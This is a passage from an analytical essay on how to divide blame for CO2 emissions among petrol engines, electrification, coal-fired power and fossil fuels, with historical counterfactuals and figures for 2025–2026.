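That makes petrol's share 22%. Taalbi and Nielsen (2021), economic historians at Lund University in Sweden, call the three types equal contenders in the public record of their data for *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption of electric and gasoline cars*, which overstates petrol's share. *The New Deal Came Too Late for Electric Vehicles*, their summary of the same research in Scientific American, puts it at 20%. These figures describe a tiny market of expensive machines, so they are weak evidence of what millions of later buyers would have wanted.

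Each type had drawbacks. Steam cars needed water and took time to warm up. Petrol cars were noisy and gave off fumes, and drivers had to start them with a hand crank that could break an arm. Electric cars were quiet and started at once, but their batteries were heavy and their owners needed somewhere to charge them. Within about ten years, petrol cars dominated the market.

The usual explanation is that electric cars cost more and performed worse. Taalbi and Nielsen tested this with data on more than 36,000 passenger-car models that American firms made between 1895 and 1942. They matched each model's specifications with local conditions, including roads and the availability of petrol and electricity. They then built a statistical model of how manufacturers chose which kind of car to make.

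Electric cars cost more on average than petrol cars, mainly because makers aimed them at rich customers. Anthropocene (2021), an environmental magazine, reports in *Q: Why did gasoline cars come to dominate the road?* that the price difference almost disappeared once researchers allowed for performance and other features. Between the mid-1890s and the mid-1910s, electric and petrol cars had similar ranges, which grew at about the same rate. Electric cars of the 1910s averaged about 90 miles on a charge.

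Infrastructure explained more. Makers of electric cars tended to be in counties where electricity had arrived early and generating capacity was growing fast. Roads mattered too, because cars with heavy batteries performed badly on muddy rural roads and best in cities with many paved streets. Private utilities saw little profit in supplying homes, and even in the early 1930s most households had no electricity or a substandard supply. Taalbi and Nielsen say the car industry became locked into petrol in the 1910s, and argue that later growth of the grid came too late to reverse this.

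They then used the model to simulate a grid that spread 15 or 20 years sooner, giving the United States in 1902 the level of electrification it actually reached in 1917 or 1922. In these simulations, most carmakers would probably have chosen electric cars, especially in and around cities. They consider a dual system the most plausible outcome, an idea they share with the historian David Kirsch, with electric cars in the cities and petrol cars for touring and the countryside. They estimate that this would have cut CO2 emissions per mile of personal travel by up to 75% in 1940.

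#### What the counterfactual leaves out

The data cover the models that makers offered, not how many cars people bought or how far they drove them. The evidence from location is also hard to interpret, because counties with early electricity were often rich and urban, and rich city-dwellers were likely customers for electric cars whether or not the grid had any effect. Taalbi and Nielsen's model includes characteristics of the local market, which should deal with part of this problem, though perhaps not all.

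The saving in CO2 also depends on how power stations would have generated the electricity. Suppose a 1940 petrol car went 15 miles on a US gallon, emitting 0.59 kilograms of CO2 per mile, and an electric car used 0.3 kilowatt-hours per mile. American power stations in 1902 burned roughly three kilograms of coal per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, charging the electric car from coal would have released more than two kilograms of CO2 per mile, nearly four times as much as the petrol car.

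By 1940 a power station needed only about 0.6 kilograms of coal per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, an electric car would have emitted 0.45 kilograms of CO2 per mile, a quarter less than the petrol car. If dams had supplied a third of the electricity, close to their actual share in the United States at the time, the saving would have been about half. The 75% saving that Taalbi and Nielsen give as an upper limit would have required a grid that relied mainly on water power or a car that used half as much electricity, which is conceivable for the small, light electric cars of the period.

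A grid that arrived 20 years early would also have supplied lamps, factories and trams. Much of that electricity would have come from coal, at a time when power stations wasted most of the coal's energy, and a figure for CO2 per mile of driving excludes those emissions. The study also does not cover lorries, tractors, ships or aircraft, and no battery of the 1920s could have powered a plane across an ocean.

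Even so, the study weakens the idea that petrol cars won because nothing else could have done the job, since an alternative was already doing it, at least in cities. If that alternative was a close substitute, the choice of the petrol engine made a real difference to emissions, which strengthens the case for blaming it.

### Alcohol and vegetable oil in the same engines

Running the same engine on a different fuel is one way to separate the engine's share of the blame from the fuel's. Diesel engines can burn vegetable oil, and one ran on peanut oil at the Paris exhibition of 1900. Refiners now turn plant oils into biodiesel, which suits modern engines better than the unprocessed oil does. Brazilians have driven cars on ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, since the 1970s.

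An engine emits nearly the same amount of CO2 per unit of energy whether it burns ethanol or petrol. A litre of ethanol releases about 1.5 kilograms of CO2, but it contains only about two thirds as much energy as a litre of petrol. Sugar cane took the carbon in ethanol out of the air a year or so earlier, while the carbon in petrol had been underground for millions of years. If farmers grow as much cane again, burning the ethanol adds no carbon to the air overall. Since the engine is the same in both cases, the fuel seems to be at fault for the carbon that petrol adds.

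In practice, producing biofuels causes emissions. Farmers use fertiliser and diesel tractors, distilleries need heat, and if fuel crops displace food crops, someone may clear a forest to grow the food. GIZ notes that international standards differ on how to count these emissions, which makes it hard to agree on which biofuels are sustainable.

Biofuels are also scarce. In 2024 they supplied 2.5 million of the 102.5 million barrels of liquid fuel that the world used each day, according to the IEA. Replacing all the petrol would take about 2.2 trillion litres of ethanol a year. Growing that much would require just over a third of the world's cropland at 4,000 litres per hectare, a typical yield for American maize, or about a fifth at 6,500, typical for Brazilian cane. Replacing diesel and jet fuel as well would require a good deal more land. Land can supply only so much energy each year, which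 was also the limit in Wrigley's calculation about firewood.

An engine can run without fossil carbon, but crops probably couldn't fuel more than a billion of them. A few million cars running on ethanol would have had little effect on the climate. Engines could not have become so numerous without cheap oil. Before the car, petrol had few uses, and refiners often treated it as an unwanted by-product of making lamp oil.

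### Suburbs and roads

Cars also changed where people live. Suppose a family moves from five kilometres outside town to twenty, and one parent drives to work 220 days a year. The extra distance is 6,600 kilometres a year, which adds about 1.1 tonnes of CO2 in the car described earlier. The engine totals already include these emissions, so attributing them to the suburb as well would count them twice. The totals leave out emissions from the coal, gas or electricity that heats a larger detached house, and from making the cement and steel in roads and bridges.

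The car arguably deserves some of the blame for this, because without it few people could live so far from shops, work and a railway station. But trains and electric trams had created suburbs before most families owned a car, and American cyclists were campaigning for better roads in the 1890s. Governments later chose to build motorways and often banned flats and shops from residential streets, which lengthened journeys further.

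The engine itself is harder to blame for sprawl. An electric car with a range of 90 miles could have handled nearly any commute, and modern electric cars use the same roads and driveways as petrol ones. Most of the sprawl would probably have happened with any cheap private vehicle. Lipsey and colleagues list the motor vehicle separately from the internal combustion engine, and the suburbs should be blamed on the motor vehicle.

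### Electric cars and the oil shock of 2026

Electric cars are regaining the market more than a century after petrol cars took over. Drivers bought more than 20 million in 2025, a quarter of all new cars, according to the IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026), which counts plug-in hybrids as electric. In July, the IEA's *Quarterly sales of electric cars break records in several key markets* (2026) raised the forecast for 2026 to 29%. The agency expects more than 60% of new cars in China to be electric this year.

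Electric cars still have only a small effect on emissions, because they make up only about 5% of the cars on the road. The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) estimates that they avoided about 100 million tonnes of CO2 in 2025, under 2% of what road vehicles emit, though extra power generation cancels part of the gain from using less oil. But they have started to affect demand for fuel. The IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025* explains that petrochemicals and aviation drove the growth in oil use in 2025, while demand for road fuel barely rose.

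Then war between the United States and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which tankers carry oil from the Persian Gulf. In January 2026 the IEA had forecast that world oil demand would rise by 930,000 barrels a day over the year. By September it expected a fall of 2.5 million, or 2.4%, as Evans (2026) reports in *Global fossil-fuel emissions set to fall in 2026 amid Hormuz crisis*. Carbon Brief reports a projected fall of 1.9% in oil emissions, with declines in every major region. This would be a drop of more than 200 million tonnes of CO2, at least twice the emissions that electric cars avoided the year before.

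China's oil emissions are falling most, by a projected 4.6%. Its use of oil for transport dropped by 16% in the second quarter, according to *China's CO2 emissions fall in Q2 2026* (Myllyvirta, 2026). In India and Japan, where governments fix the price of road fuel, CSIRO reports that road transport emissions did not drop in response to the closure.

The 2026 shock is another test of how much blame belongs to engines and how much to fuel. Oil emissions fell because fuel was scarce and expensive, even though nearly all the engines from 2025 still existed. But emissions fell by only about 2% in what the IEA describes as the largest energy shock in history. People who own a petrol car and live far from work can't easily stop buying petrol, so the engines already on the road keep demand for oil high even when the price jumps.

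Experts disagree about whether the fall in emissions will last. In an interview for *Heat-trapping carbon pollution drops, but scientists cite the Iran war* (Borenstein 2026), Glen Peters of the Global Carbon Project argues that the sudden drop points to the war, because a shift to clean energy would have produced a slow peak and a gradual decline. People hoped for a cleaner recovery after the recession of 2009 and the pandemic of 2020, but emissions rebounded. Niklas Höhne of the NewClimate Institute in Germany thinks that some of the changes are permanent, especially the move to electric cars and lorries in Asia. The IEA's latest outlook partly supports Höhne, since the agency expects the crisis to speed up the switch to electricity, as Evans (2026) reports in *"Largest energy shock in history" is "turbocharging" electrification*.

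Both may be right, because cars last a long time. About 97% of the new cars bought in Norway in 2025 were electric, but most of the cars on its roads still had a petrol or diesel engine.

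## Coal-fired power stations and electrification

An electric car has no exhaust pipe, but charging it may release CO2 at a power station. Power stations emit more CO2 than any other sector, so the totals for steam power, electrification and coal depend heavily on which of them gets the blame for those emissions.

### From the furnace to the socket

Burning a kilogram of good hard coal releases about 7.3 kilowatt-hours of heat and 2.5 kilograms of CO2, or 0.34 kilograms of CO2 per kilowatt-hour of heat. No more CO2 forms after the furnace, but each later stage loses some energy, so the CO2 per remaining kilowatt-hour rises. The table tracks 100 kilowatt-hours of heat, and the 34 kilograms of CO2 emitted in producing it, through a typical station.

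| Stage | Share of energy passed on | Energy left, kWh | CO2 per kWh left, kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal in the furnace | | 100 | 0.34 |
| Boiler | 90% | 90 | 0.38 |
| Steam turbine | 43% | 38.7 | 0.88 |
| Generator | 98.5% | 38.1 | 0.89 |
| After the station's own mills, fans and pumps | 93% | 35.5 | 0.96 |
| Grid | 92% | 32.6 | 1.04 |

The boiler loses about a tenth of the coal's heat, mostly in hot gas that goes up the chimney. Steam enters the turbine at around 540 °C and expands through rows of blades, pushing them round. It then passes into a condenser, as in Watt's engine, where cold water turns it back into liquid for the boiler. About half the coal's energy leaves with the cooling water and ends up in a river or in the plume above a cooling tower.

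Better engineering can reduce this loss but not remove it. The largest share of heat that any engine can turn into motion is 1 − T₁/T₂, where T₂ is the temperature at which heat enters and T₁ the temperature at which it leaves, both in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273). For steam at 813 K and a condenser at 308 K, the limit is 62%. Real turbines convert much less, partly because much of the heat enters at only about 350 °C, as the water boils. The best new coal stations heat their steam to 600 °C or more and turn about 45% of the coal's energy into electricity, which lowers their emissions to about 0.76 kilograms per kilowatt-hour.

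The customer's equipment wastes some of the electricity too. An electric motor turns around 90% of the electricity it uses into motion. An old filament bulb turned about 5% into light, which was less than 2% of the energy in the coal.

### A gas plant with two turbines

Many gas-fired stations contain both a combustion turbine and a steam turbine, in what engineers call a combined cycle. The combustion turbine works like a jet engine but drives a generator, and it turns about 40% of the gas's heat into electricity. Its exhaust, at about 600 °C, is hot enough to boil water for the steam turbine, which converts another 20%.

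Burning natural gas releases about 0.2 kilograms of CO2 per kilowatt-hour of heat. At 60% efficiency, that becomes 0.34 kilograms per kilowatt-hour of electricity, little more than a third of the coal station's 0.96. (Older plants do worse, and methane leaking from wells and pipes causes extra warming that this figure leaves out.)

Allocating the plant's emissions by electricity output assigns a third to steam and two thirds to internal combustion. But the steam turbine burns no fuel of its own. Without it, the plant would release just as much CO2 and generate a third less electricity, so it would emit 0.5 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. One could fairly blame the combustion turbine for all the CO2 and credit the steam turbine with reducing the plant's emissions per kilowatt-hour.

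### The same smoke under steam, electricity or coal

Thomas Edison's Pearl Street station, which opened in New York in 1882, used piston steam engines. Two years later the engineer Charles Parsons built the first practical steam turbine. A piston has to stop and reverse at the end of every stroke, while a turbine keeps spinning in one direction at high speed, which suits a generator. Engineers could also build turbines far larger than any piston engine. By the 1910s utilities were choosing turbines for nearly all their big new stations.

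Turbines fit most naturally under steam power, but they could also count as part of electrification, because Parsons designed the first one to drive a generator and this became their main use. The list of 24 general-purpose technologies has no separate entry for turbines, so it doesn't show which category they belong to.

Power stations released an average of 435 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour in 2025, according to the IEA's *Electricity 2026* (2026). They generated roughly 31,700 billion kilowatt-hours, so they released about 13.8 billion tonnes, or 36% of the world's fossil CO2. Coal stations released about 10 billion tonnes of this, gas stations about 3 billion, and oil stations most of the rest.

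The EDGAR database gives a higher share. Argus Media's *Global GHG emissions reached fresh high in 2025* (2026) reports that EDGAR attributes nearly 30% of all greenhouse gas emissions to the power sector, and that CO2 makes up 73.8% of the total. Since power stations emit little besides CO2, the sector must produce about 40% of CO2 emissions. EDGAR's category includes plants that supply heat to buildings and factories, which probably explains much of the difference.

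| What one counts | CO2 in 2025, billion tonnes | Share of fossil CO2 |
|---|---|---|
| Steam: piston engines only | close to 0 | close to 0 |
| Steam: turbines as well | about 11 | 29% |
| Electrification: all power stations | about 14 | 36% |
| Electrification: only the energy lost in the grid | about 1 | 3% |
| Coal: power stations only | about 10 | 26% |
| Coal: all uses | about 16 | 42% |

The rows overlap, so they should not be added up.

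The 3% comes from treating electricity as only an energy carrier, a way of delivering energy produced from another source. On this view, a power line is like the hot-water pipe from a boiler. The boiler burns a little more gas to make up for the heat the pipe loses, but the rest of the gas has nothing to do with the pipe. The comparison describes the physics well, but it is weaker at explaining why people burn the fuel, because a house with hot taps uses more hot water than one where somebody has to carry it from the stove.

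Turbines make an even larger difference to steam's total since 1850. If steam piston engines produced a quarter of the fossil CO2 released before 1960 and almost none since, they emitted about 75 billion tonnes, or 4% of all fossil CO2 to date. If power stations produced a tenth of fossil CO2 before 1960 and a third of it afterwards, they emitted about 550 billion tonnes, of which steam turbines might account for 85%. Counting turbines would then raise steam's share from 4% to nearly 30%. These assumptions are rough, but steam's share without turbines would be small under any plausible alternative.

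### Electricity without coal

Electricity could be generated without coal from the start. In September 1882, the month Pearl Street opened, a paper manufacturer in Appleton, Wisconsin, started a small power station driven by a river. A much larger one opened at Niagara Falls in 1895, with generators of 5,000 horsepower each, and by the end of 1896 it was supplying Buffalo, about 40 kilometres away.

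British cotton mill owners had turned away from water power partly because the best streams were far from the towns. Transmitting electricity over a distance, as was done at Niagara, removed that drawback. A power line could have carried energy from those streams to Manchester, but it would not have solved the problem of low water in dry summers.

Renewable sources generated more of the world's electricity than coal in 2025, for the first time since 1919, according to Energy Connects' *Renewables Topped Coal in Global Power Mix in 2025, Ember Says* (2026). In 1919 these sources were almost entirely hydropower, and the world used very little electricity by today's standards.

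National grids now differ greatly in how much CO2 they cause. The figures below for the European Union, China, India and the world are the IEA's for 2025, and those for Norway, France and Poland are rough estimates.

| Grid | Grams of CO2 per kWh | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | about 10 | Hydropower |
| France | about 20 | Nuclear power and hydropower |
| European Union | 170 | Nuclear power, wind, gas, solar and hydropower |
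| World | 435 | Coal, renewables and gas |
| China | 530 | Coal (55%) |
| Poland | 550–600 | Coal |
| India | 695 | Coal (71%) |

A refrigerator that uses 200 kilowatt-hours a year causes about 2 kilograms of CO2 in Norway and 139 kilograms in India. The machine and the service are the same in both countries, so the difference is good evidence that the emissions come from the fuel and not from the use of electricity.

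France is a more useful example than Norway, because few countries have Norway's mountains and rainfall. In 1973 France got about two thirds of its electricity from oil, coal and gas. The government responded to the oil crisis by building dozens of nuclear reactors. By 1990 France generated more than twice as much electricity and got only about a tenth of it from fossil fuels. Nuclear stations also use steam turbines, so the French example is also evidence that steam power itself is not to blame.

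But most countries electrified differently from these examples. Coal's share of world electricity did not fall below a third until 2025. In the places where most people live, engineers built grids around coal because it was cheap and they could put a coal station almost anywhere. Before nuclear power, a flat country with few rivers could generate electricity on a large scale only by burning coal, oil or gas. In Southeast Asia, coal's share is still rising. The IEA reports that it reached 48% in 2025, up from 37% ten years before.

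### Demand that only electricity could create

Electricity replaced lamps and engines that people already used, but it also created uses for energy that hardly existed before, which weakens the carrier argument.

Aluminium is the clearest case. Chemists could make only small, expensive amounts of it until 1886, when Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found a way to extract it by passing a current through molten minerals. Its price fell by more than 90% in about ten years. A modern smelter uses around 14 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, so making a kilogram with coal power emits more than 13 kilograms of CO2. Hydropower cuts this to almost nothing, though the smelter's carbon electrodes still give off about 1.5 kilograms. An aluminium company was one of the first big customers for Niagara's hydropower. Today China makes more than half the world's aluminium,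 much of it with coal power.

Cooling is a larger and faster-growing use. Evans reports that the IEA expects demand for cooling to overtake demand for heating in 2026. The agency also expects cooling to account for 40% of the growth in useful energy over the next decade. Useful energy is the heat, cold, light or motion that people get from their equipment. Cooling did not strictly require electricity, since brewers and meat packers were already using steam-driven compressors to cool their stores in the nineteenth century, but steam engines were impractical for cooling homes. Air conditioning on a coal-heavy grid also adds to warming, which increases demand for air conditioning.

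Much the same is true of washing machines, lifts and dentists' drills. A steam engine needs a boiler, a supply of coal and someone to tend it, which makes sense for a cotton mill but not for a tailor. With a grid, the tailor can use a hundredth of a horsepower for ten minutes and pay only for that. Through coal-fired grids, millions of people who could never have run a steam engine became indirect users of coal.

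Power stations became the main users of coal in Britain during the twentieth century. In 1917, electricity works burned only 4% of the coal in the official breakdown. By 1980, power stations were burning nearly three quarters of Britain's coal. The country's total coal use had fallen because homes, railways and gas works had largely stopped using it. Some of the power stations' coal replaced coal once burned elsewhere, as when a family swapped its coal fire for an electric heater, so not all of it was extra. Even so, British mines would have sold far less coal without the grid.

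Global demand for electricity is still growing quickly. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) forecasts growth of 3.6% in 2026, up from 3% in 2025, and 7% in India. It lists industry, household appliances, air conditioning, electric vehicles and data centres among the causes.

### Steam engines and motors in the factory

Factories are a fairer test of electrification than bedrooms or smelters, because motors there took over work that steam engines were already doing. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts connected the shaft to each machine. The shaft had to turn all day even if only a few machines were in use, and friction in the shafts and belts could waste a third to a half of the power. In the United States, electric motors drove less than 5% of factory machinery in 1899 and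 about 80% by 1930.

Suppose a decent factory engine in 1900 burned 2 kilograms of coal for each kilowatt-hour at the shaft, and the belts and shafting lost 40% of that energy. Each kilowatt-hour that reached a machine then took 3.3 kilograms of coal. American power stations in 1902 burned about 3 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. If the power line lost 10% and the motor 15%, electric power took 3.9 kilograms for the same work. Electrification would then have raised coal use by nearly a fifth at first.

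Larger turbines and hotter steam soon made power stations much more efficient. On the same assumptions, electric drive needed about 1.8 kilograms of coal in 1920, when power stations burned around 1.4 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. By 1940 it needed 0.8 kilograms, a quarter of what the steam engine of 1900 had used.

In 1902, whether switching to an electric motor saved coal depended on the engine it replaced. A small, worn engine might burn twice as much coal as a good one, so replacing it would have saved coal. Factories on Niagara's power lines used no coal for their electricity. The calculation also ignores that a motor can be off when its machine is idle. Electrification probably lowered coal use per unit of work in most factories within about ten years, and in many immediately.

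The power of the engines and motors installed in American factories roughly quadrupled between 1899 and 1929. If factories used their machinery as heavily as before, and coal per unit of work fell by about two thirds, they would have needed somewhat more coal in 1929 than in 1899. However, hydropower supplied about a third of the electricity, which might have brought coal use below its 1899 level. Some of the growth in power was probably a rebound effect, because electric drive made power cheaper and allowed owners to put machines wherever the work needed them. Much of the growth would have happened anyway as the economy grew.

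### How electrification became the main remedy

A petrol engine needs liquid fuel, while an electric motor can use energy from any source that can supply a grid. This flexibility once gave coal millions of new customers, and most plans to stop burning coal now rely on it. These plans involve replacing coal and gas in power stations and switching cars, heating and industry to electricity.

The emissions saved by switching from petrol to electric cars depend on the grid. An electric car that uses 0.2 kilowatt-hours per kilometre causes about 140 grams of CO2 per kilometre in India, 87 grams at the world average and 2 grams in Norway. A petrol car that uses seven litres per 100 kilometres emits about 160 grams per kilometre. These figures leave out grid losses and the manufacture of the car and its battery, so in India the electric car may have little or no advantage until the grid improves.

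*Global Electricity Review 2026* (Fulghum, Suarez and colleagues, 2026), a report from the energy think tank Ember, finds that solar output rose by 30% in 2025 to 2,778 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours). It had doubled in three years and grown more than tenfold in ten. Wind output rose by 8.2%. Low-carbon sources added 887 terawatt-hours while demand rose by 849, so generation from fossil fuels fell by 0.2%. Earlier falls this century had come in recessions or unusually mild years, but in 2025 the world economy grew at about its normal rate, and fossil generation fell in both China and India.

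Solar panels produce nothing at night, and the usual solution is to store some of their output. Battery prices fell by 20% in 2024 and 45% in 2025. Fulghum and colleagues calculate that the batteries installed in 2025 could move 14% of that year's new solar output from midday to other hours.

The IEA expects power-station emissions to rise by 1% in 2026, even with another 600 terawatt-hours of solar output. Some countries went back from gas to coal after the closure of the Strait of Hormuz cut off nearly 20% of the world's liquefied natural gas, and the weather also raised coal and oil use. For 2026 to 2030, the IEA forecasts that CO2 per kilowatt-hour will fall by 3.7% a year while electricity use rises by 3.6% a year. These rates almost cancel out, so emissions would stay near their 2025 level, even though the grid would release 17% less CO2 per kilowatt-hour by 2030.

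Electricity still provides only 23% of the energy delivered to homes, vehicles and businesses, according to an IEA study reported in *Cost-effective electrification could raise electricity share to 35 per cent by 2035* (Das, 2026). The IEA thinks technologies that already make economic sense could raise this share to about 35% by 2035. According to Evans, the UN climate conference in Antalya in November 2026 considered that figure as a global goal but did not adopt it.

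The Energy Transitions Commission, a coalition, estimates in its *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026) that clean electricity met only about 40% of the growth in all energy demand in 2025. CSIRO projects that solar, wind and electric vehicles will avoid about 0.5 billion tonnes more CO2 in 2026 than in 2025, offsetting about two thirds of the emissions growth that rising demand would otherwise cause. Corinne Le Quéré of the University of East Anglia, who led the analysis, told the Global Carbon Project that a further acceleration could reverse the growth in global emissions within a few years.

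### Past emissions and future cuts

Someone who blames electrification for 550 billion tonnes of CO2 might be expected to credit it for the emissions it now prevents. Consistency requires at least that the same rule apply to both. If electrification isn't to blame for coal emissions because electricity only carries energy, then the credit for replacing coal belongs to solar panels and wind turbines rather than to electrification.

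The credit is also much harder to measure than the blame. A power station's emissions follow from the coal it burned, while avoided emissions depend on a guess about what would have happened otherwise. Published figures for 2025 differ by a factor of about four:

- The IEA credits solar panels and wind turbines added since 2019 with avoiding 2.6 billion tonnes of CO2.
- Carbon Brief's *Clean energy pushes fossil-fuel power into reverse for ‘first time ever’* reports Ember's estimate of 4.1 billion tonnes for the growth of wind and solar since 2000, counting other greenhouse gases as well.
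- Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025*, give 10.3 billion tonnes for clean electricity sources. That is about what fossil-fuelled stations would have released if they had generated all the electricity that came from dams, reactors, wind and sun.

Most of these savings should not count as a credit to electrification. When a solar farm replaces a coal station, the power sector's emissions total already reflects the saving, so subtracting it again would count it twice. A separate credit makes sense only where electricity replaces fuel that people would have burned elsewhere, such as petrol in cars or gas in home boilers. The IEA estimates that electric cars avoided 100 million tonnes in 2025 and heat pumps 90 million, before allowing for all the extra generation they need. Together that is about 1.4% of what power stations released.

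By the same reasoning, electrification deserves some credit for the past, because motors replaced inefficient factory engines and electric trains replaced steam locomotives. The figure of 550 billion tonnes does not subtract emissions from the coal those engines and locomotives would have burned. The net figure is therefore lower, though perhaps not by much, because people used so little electricity before 1960.

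Future cuts will not undo the warming that past emissions have caused, because they don't remove CO2 already in the air. A forecaster who wants to know whether earlier technologies did serious harm should therefore count past emissions in full. Future cuts are relevant to forecasting how well people repair such harm once they have noticed it. Electrification's record on this is mixed. Engineers had clean hydropower at Niagara in 1895, but coal still supplied a third of the world's electricity 130 years later.

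## Fossil fuels as the cause

The hydroelectric generators at Niagara do the same job as those in a coal-fired power station, but only the coal-fired station adds CO2 to the air. An obvious conclusion is that the fuel is to blame, not the machine. On this view, coal, oil and gas caused climate change, and it hardly matters whether people burned them in locomotives, cars, power stations or kitchen stoves.

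Chemistry supports treating fossil fuels as the cause. A kilogram of coal releases the same amount of CO2 in any fire that burns it completely. A more efficient engine gets more work out of the coal but doesn't change that amount.

### Emissions from each fuel

Friedlingstein and colleagues publish emissions for each fuel in every year since 1850. Adding up the years, and including their estimate for land use, gives these totals:

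| Source | CO2 released 1850–2024, billion tonnes | Share of fossil CO2 | Share of all CO2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 845 | 46% | 31% |
| Oil | 640 | 35% | 23% |
| Natural gas | 275 | 15% | 10% |
| Limestone heated to make cement | 50 | 3% | 2% |
| Flaring and other sources | 35 | 2% | 1% |
| Land clearing and other land use | 915 | | 33% |

The table does not subtract the about 20 billion tonnes that cement has since reabsorbed from the air. The fossil total is accurate to about 5%, far better than the land-use figure.

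Coal produced 86% of fossil CO2 before 1950. Oil released more than coal every year from 1968 to 2004, and then coal moved ahead again, mainly because of growth in China. About half of the CO2 that coal has released since 1850 dates from 1990 or later, so modern power stations and steelworks account for more of coal's total than Victorian mills do.

For the same amount of heat, oil releases about 20% less CO2 than coal, and natural gas about 40% less. Gas releases the least CO2 because it is mostly methane, which has four hydrogen atoms for each carbon atom, and burning hydrogen produces water rather than CO2.

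One argument for blaming coal, oil and gas is that they account for emissions that no engine or power station produced. They also produced about 95% of fossil CO2, but that follows from the definition of "fossil CO2" and is not a reason to blame them.

### Fires that drive no engine

To make iron, for example, workers fill a blast furnace with iron ore, limestone and coke, which is coal baked until little but carbon remains. Hot air blown in at the bottom burns the coke to carbon monoxide. This gas rises through the ore and removes its oxygen, leaving iron and CO2. The coke supplies both the heat and the carbon monoxide, and none of it drives machinery. Steelmaking releases about 2.7 billion tonnes of CO2 a year on site, or 7% of all fossil CO2 emissions.

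Power stations produced about 36% of fossil CO2 in 2025 and internal combustion engines about 25%, which leaves 39%. Limestone, flaring and a few other chemical sources account for four or five percentage points of that. The rest, roughly a third of the total or 13 billion tonnes a year, comes mostly from furnaces, kilns, boilers and stoves.

Perhaps 8 billion tonnes of this is from process heat, the heat that factories use directly in making things such as steel, bricks and fertiliser. Homes, shops and offices burn fuel that releases about 3 billion tonnes. Most of the rest comes from oil refineries and from plants that pipe hot water to whole districts. (A little of it does come from engines, such as the gas turbines that push gas along pipelines.)

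Home heating is easy to overlook because each fire is small. A British home that burns 11,500 kilowatt-hours of gas a year releases about 2.3 tonnes of CO2. A petrol car that uses seven litres per 100 kilometres would have to travel about 14,000 kilometres to emit as much.

The same subtraction works for the past, though less reliably. If steam piston engines released about 75 billion tonnes, power stations 550 billion and internal combustion engines 370 billion, then about 850 billion of the 1,850 billion tonnes of fossil CO2 remain. Excluding limestone and flaring leaves somewhere around 780 billion tonnes, or 40% of the total. Because this figure depends on three rough estimates, it could easily be off by 200 billion. Even so, blaming only engines and electricity leaves out a very large amount of CO2.

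One explanation is that engines helped people burn fossil fuels for heat. Steam engines blew air into blast furnaces, trains carried coal for heating homes, and a modern gas boiler needs an electric pump. But this help was not always essential, since Londoners heated their homes with coal long before anyone built a steam engine.

Alternatively, people might have found the heat elsewhere. Ironmakers used charcoal for centuries, and some in Brazil still do. At 0.7 tonnes of charcoal per tonne of iron, the 1.3 billion tonnes of iron that the world's blast furnaces make each year would take 910 million tonnes of charcoal. A good eucalyptus plantation yields about 5 tonnes of charcoal per hectare a year, so iron alone would require some 180 million hectares of trees, more than half the area of India. People could have had some of this heat without fossil fuels, but far less than the present amount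 until electricity became cheap and clean.

### Land, limestone and cattle

Blaming fossil fuels leaves out the third of human CO2 emissions that comes from land use. People have released more CO2 since 1850 by clearing forests, ploughing grassland and draining peat than by burning coal.

Friedlingstein and colleagues estimate land-use emissions in 1850 at 2.7 billion tonnes, about 14 times the 0.2 billion from fossil fuels.

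Hausfather and Friedlingstein describe emissions from land use and fossil fuels as approximately equal in the first half of the twentieth century, but the yearly figures converged more slowly. In 1900 land use released 4.5 billion tonnes and fossil fuels 2.0 billion. By the 1940s the gap had narrowed to about 17%, but land use stayed ahead until 1957. Over the half-century, land use released about 260 billion tonnes, against 180 billion from fossil fuels and cement.

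The running totals took even longer to cross. Counting from 1850, fossil emissions overtook land-use emissions only in about 1984.

These dates depend on uncertain estimates. Researchers can't measure the carbon in a forest felled in 1870, so they reconstruct it from records of land use and typical amounts of carbon per hectare. Friedlingstein and colleagues average three such models, whose totals for 1850–2024 range from about 770 to 1,060 billion tonnes of CO2. Another group of models, which simulate vegetation growth, gives only about 590 billion. At that figure, fossil fuels would have overtaken land use well before 1984, but land use would still account for almost a quarter of the CO2.

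Someone who blames fossil fuels can reasonably argue that these fuels contributed to some land clearing, because railways and steamships carried grain from newly ploughed prairies to Europe, and loggers now use chainsaws and diesel trucks. But coal also spared many woods that people would otherwise have cut for fuel, and nobody has worked out which effect was larger.

The other reply is that forests can grow back. Between 2015 and 2024, deforestation released about 7 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, while regrowing forests absorbed nearly 5 billion. Carbon from burned coal can't return underground that quickly. Fossil emissions are therefore harder to reverse, but clearing land has still caused warming.

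Cement is a much smaller exception. Cement makers heat limestone, which is mostly calcium carbonate, until it splits into lime and CO2. Every 100 kilograms of pure limestone gives 56 kilograms of lime and 44 kilograms of CO2. The carbon comes from the rock, so a kiln heated by solar power would release the same amount of CO2 from the limestone. In 2024 this reaction released about 1.5 billion tonnes of CO2.

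Cement slowly reabsorbs some of the CO2 as it ages. Hausfather and Friedlingstein put cement's share of the 2025 total at 3.8% before this uptake and 1.9% after it. The 1.9% figure is probably too low, because the 2026 carbon budget assumes less reabsorption, according to Carbon Brief. That change largely explains why the budget's estimates of past fossil emissions are about 0.3 billion tonnes a year higher than in the previous edition. With this correction, cement's net share would be nearer 2.5%.

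Farming also adds methane, which is not included in counts of CO2. Microbes produce it in the stomachs of cattle and sheep and in the mud of flooded rice fields. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, estimated in 2021 that methane had caused about 0.5 °C of warming and CO2 about 0.8 °C, with pollution particles offsetting part of the total. Farming produces about 40% of the methane that people cause, so its methane alone may account for about 0.2 °C. Another third of the methane leaks from coal mines, oil wells and gas pipes, and should be attributed to fossil fuels.

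### Tracing emissions to producers

People who blame fossil fuels often mean the companies that sold them. In *Tracing anthropogenic carbon dioxide and methane emissions to fossil fuel and cement producers* (2014), Richard Heede of the Climate Accountability Institute, a small American research group, traced 63% of the world's industrial CO2 and methane emissions between 1751 and 2010 to 90 large producers. These emissions totalled 914 billion tonnes, with methane counted as the amount of CO2 that would cause the same warming.

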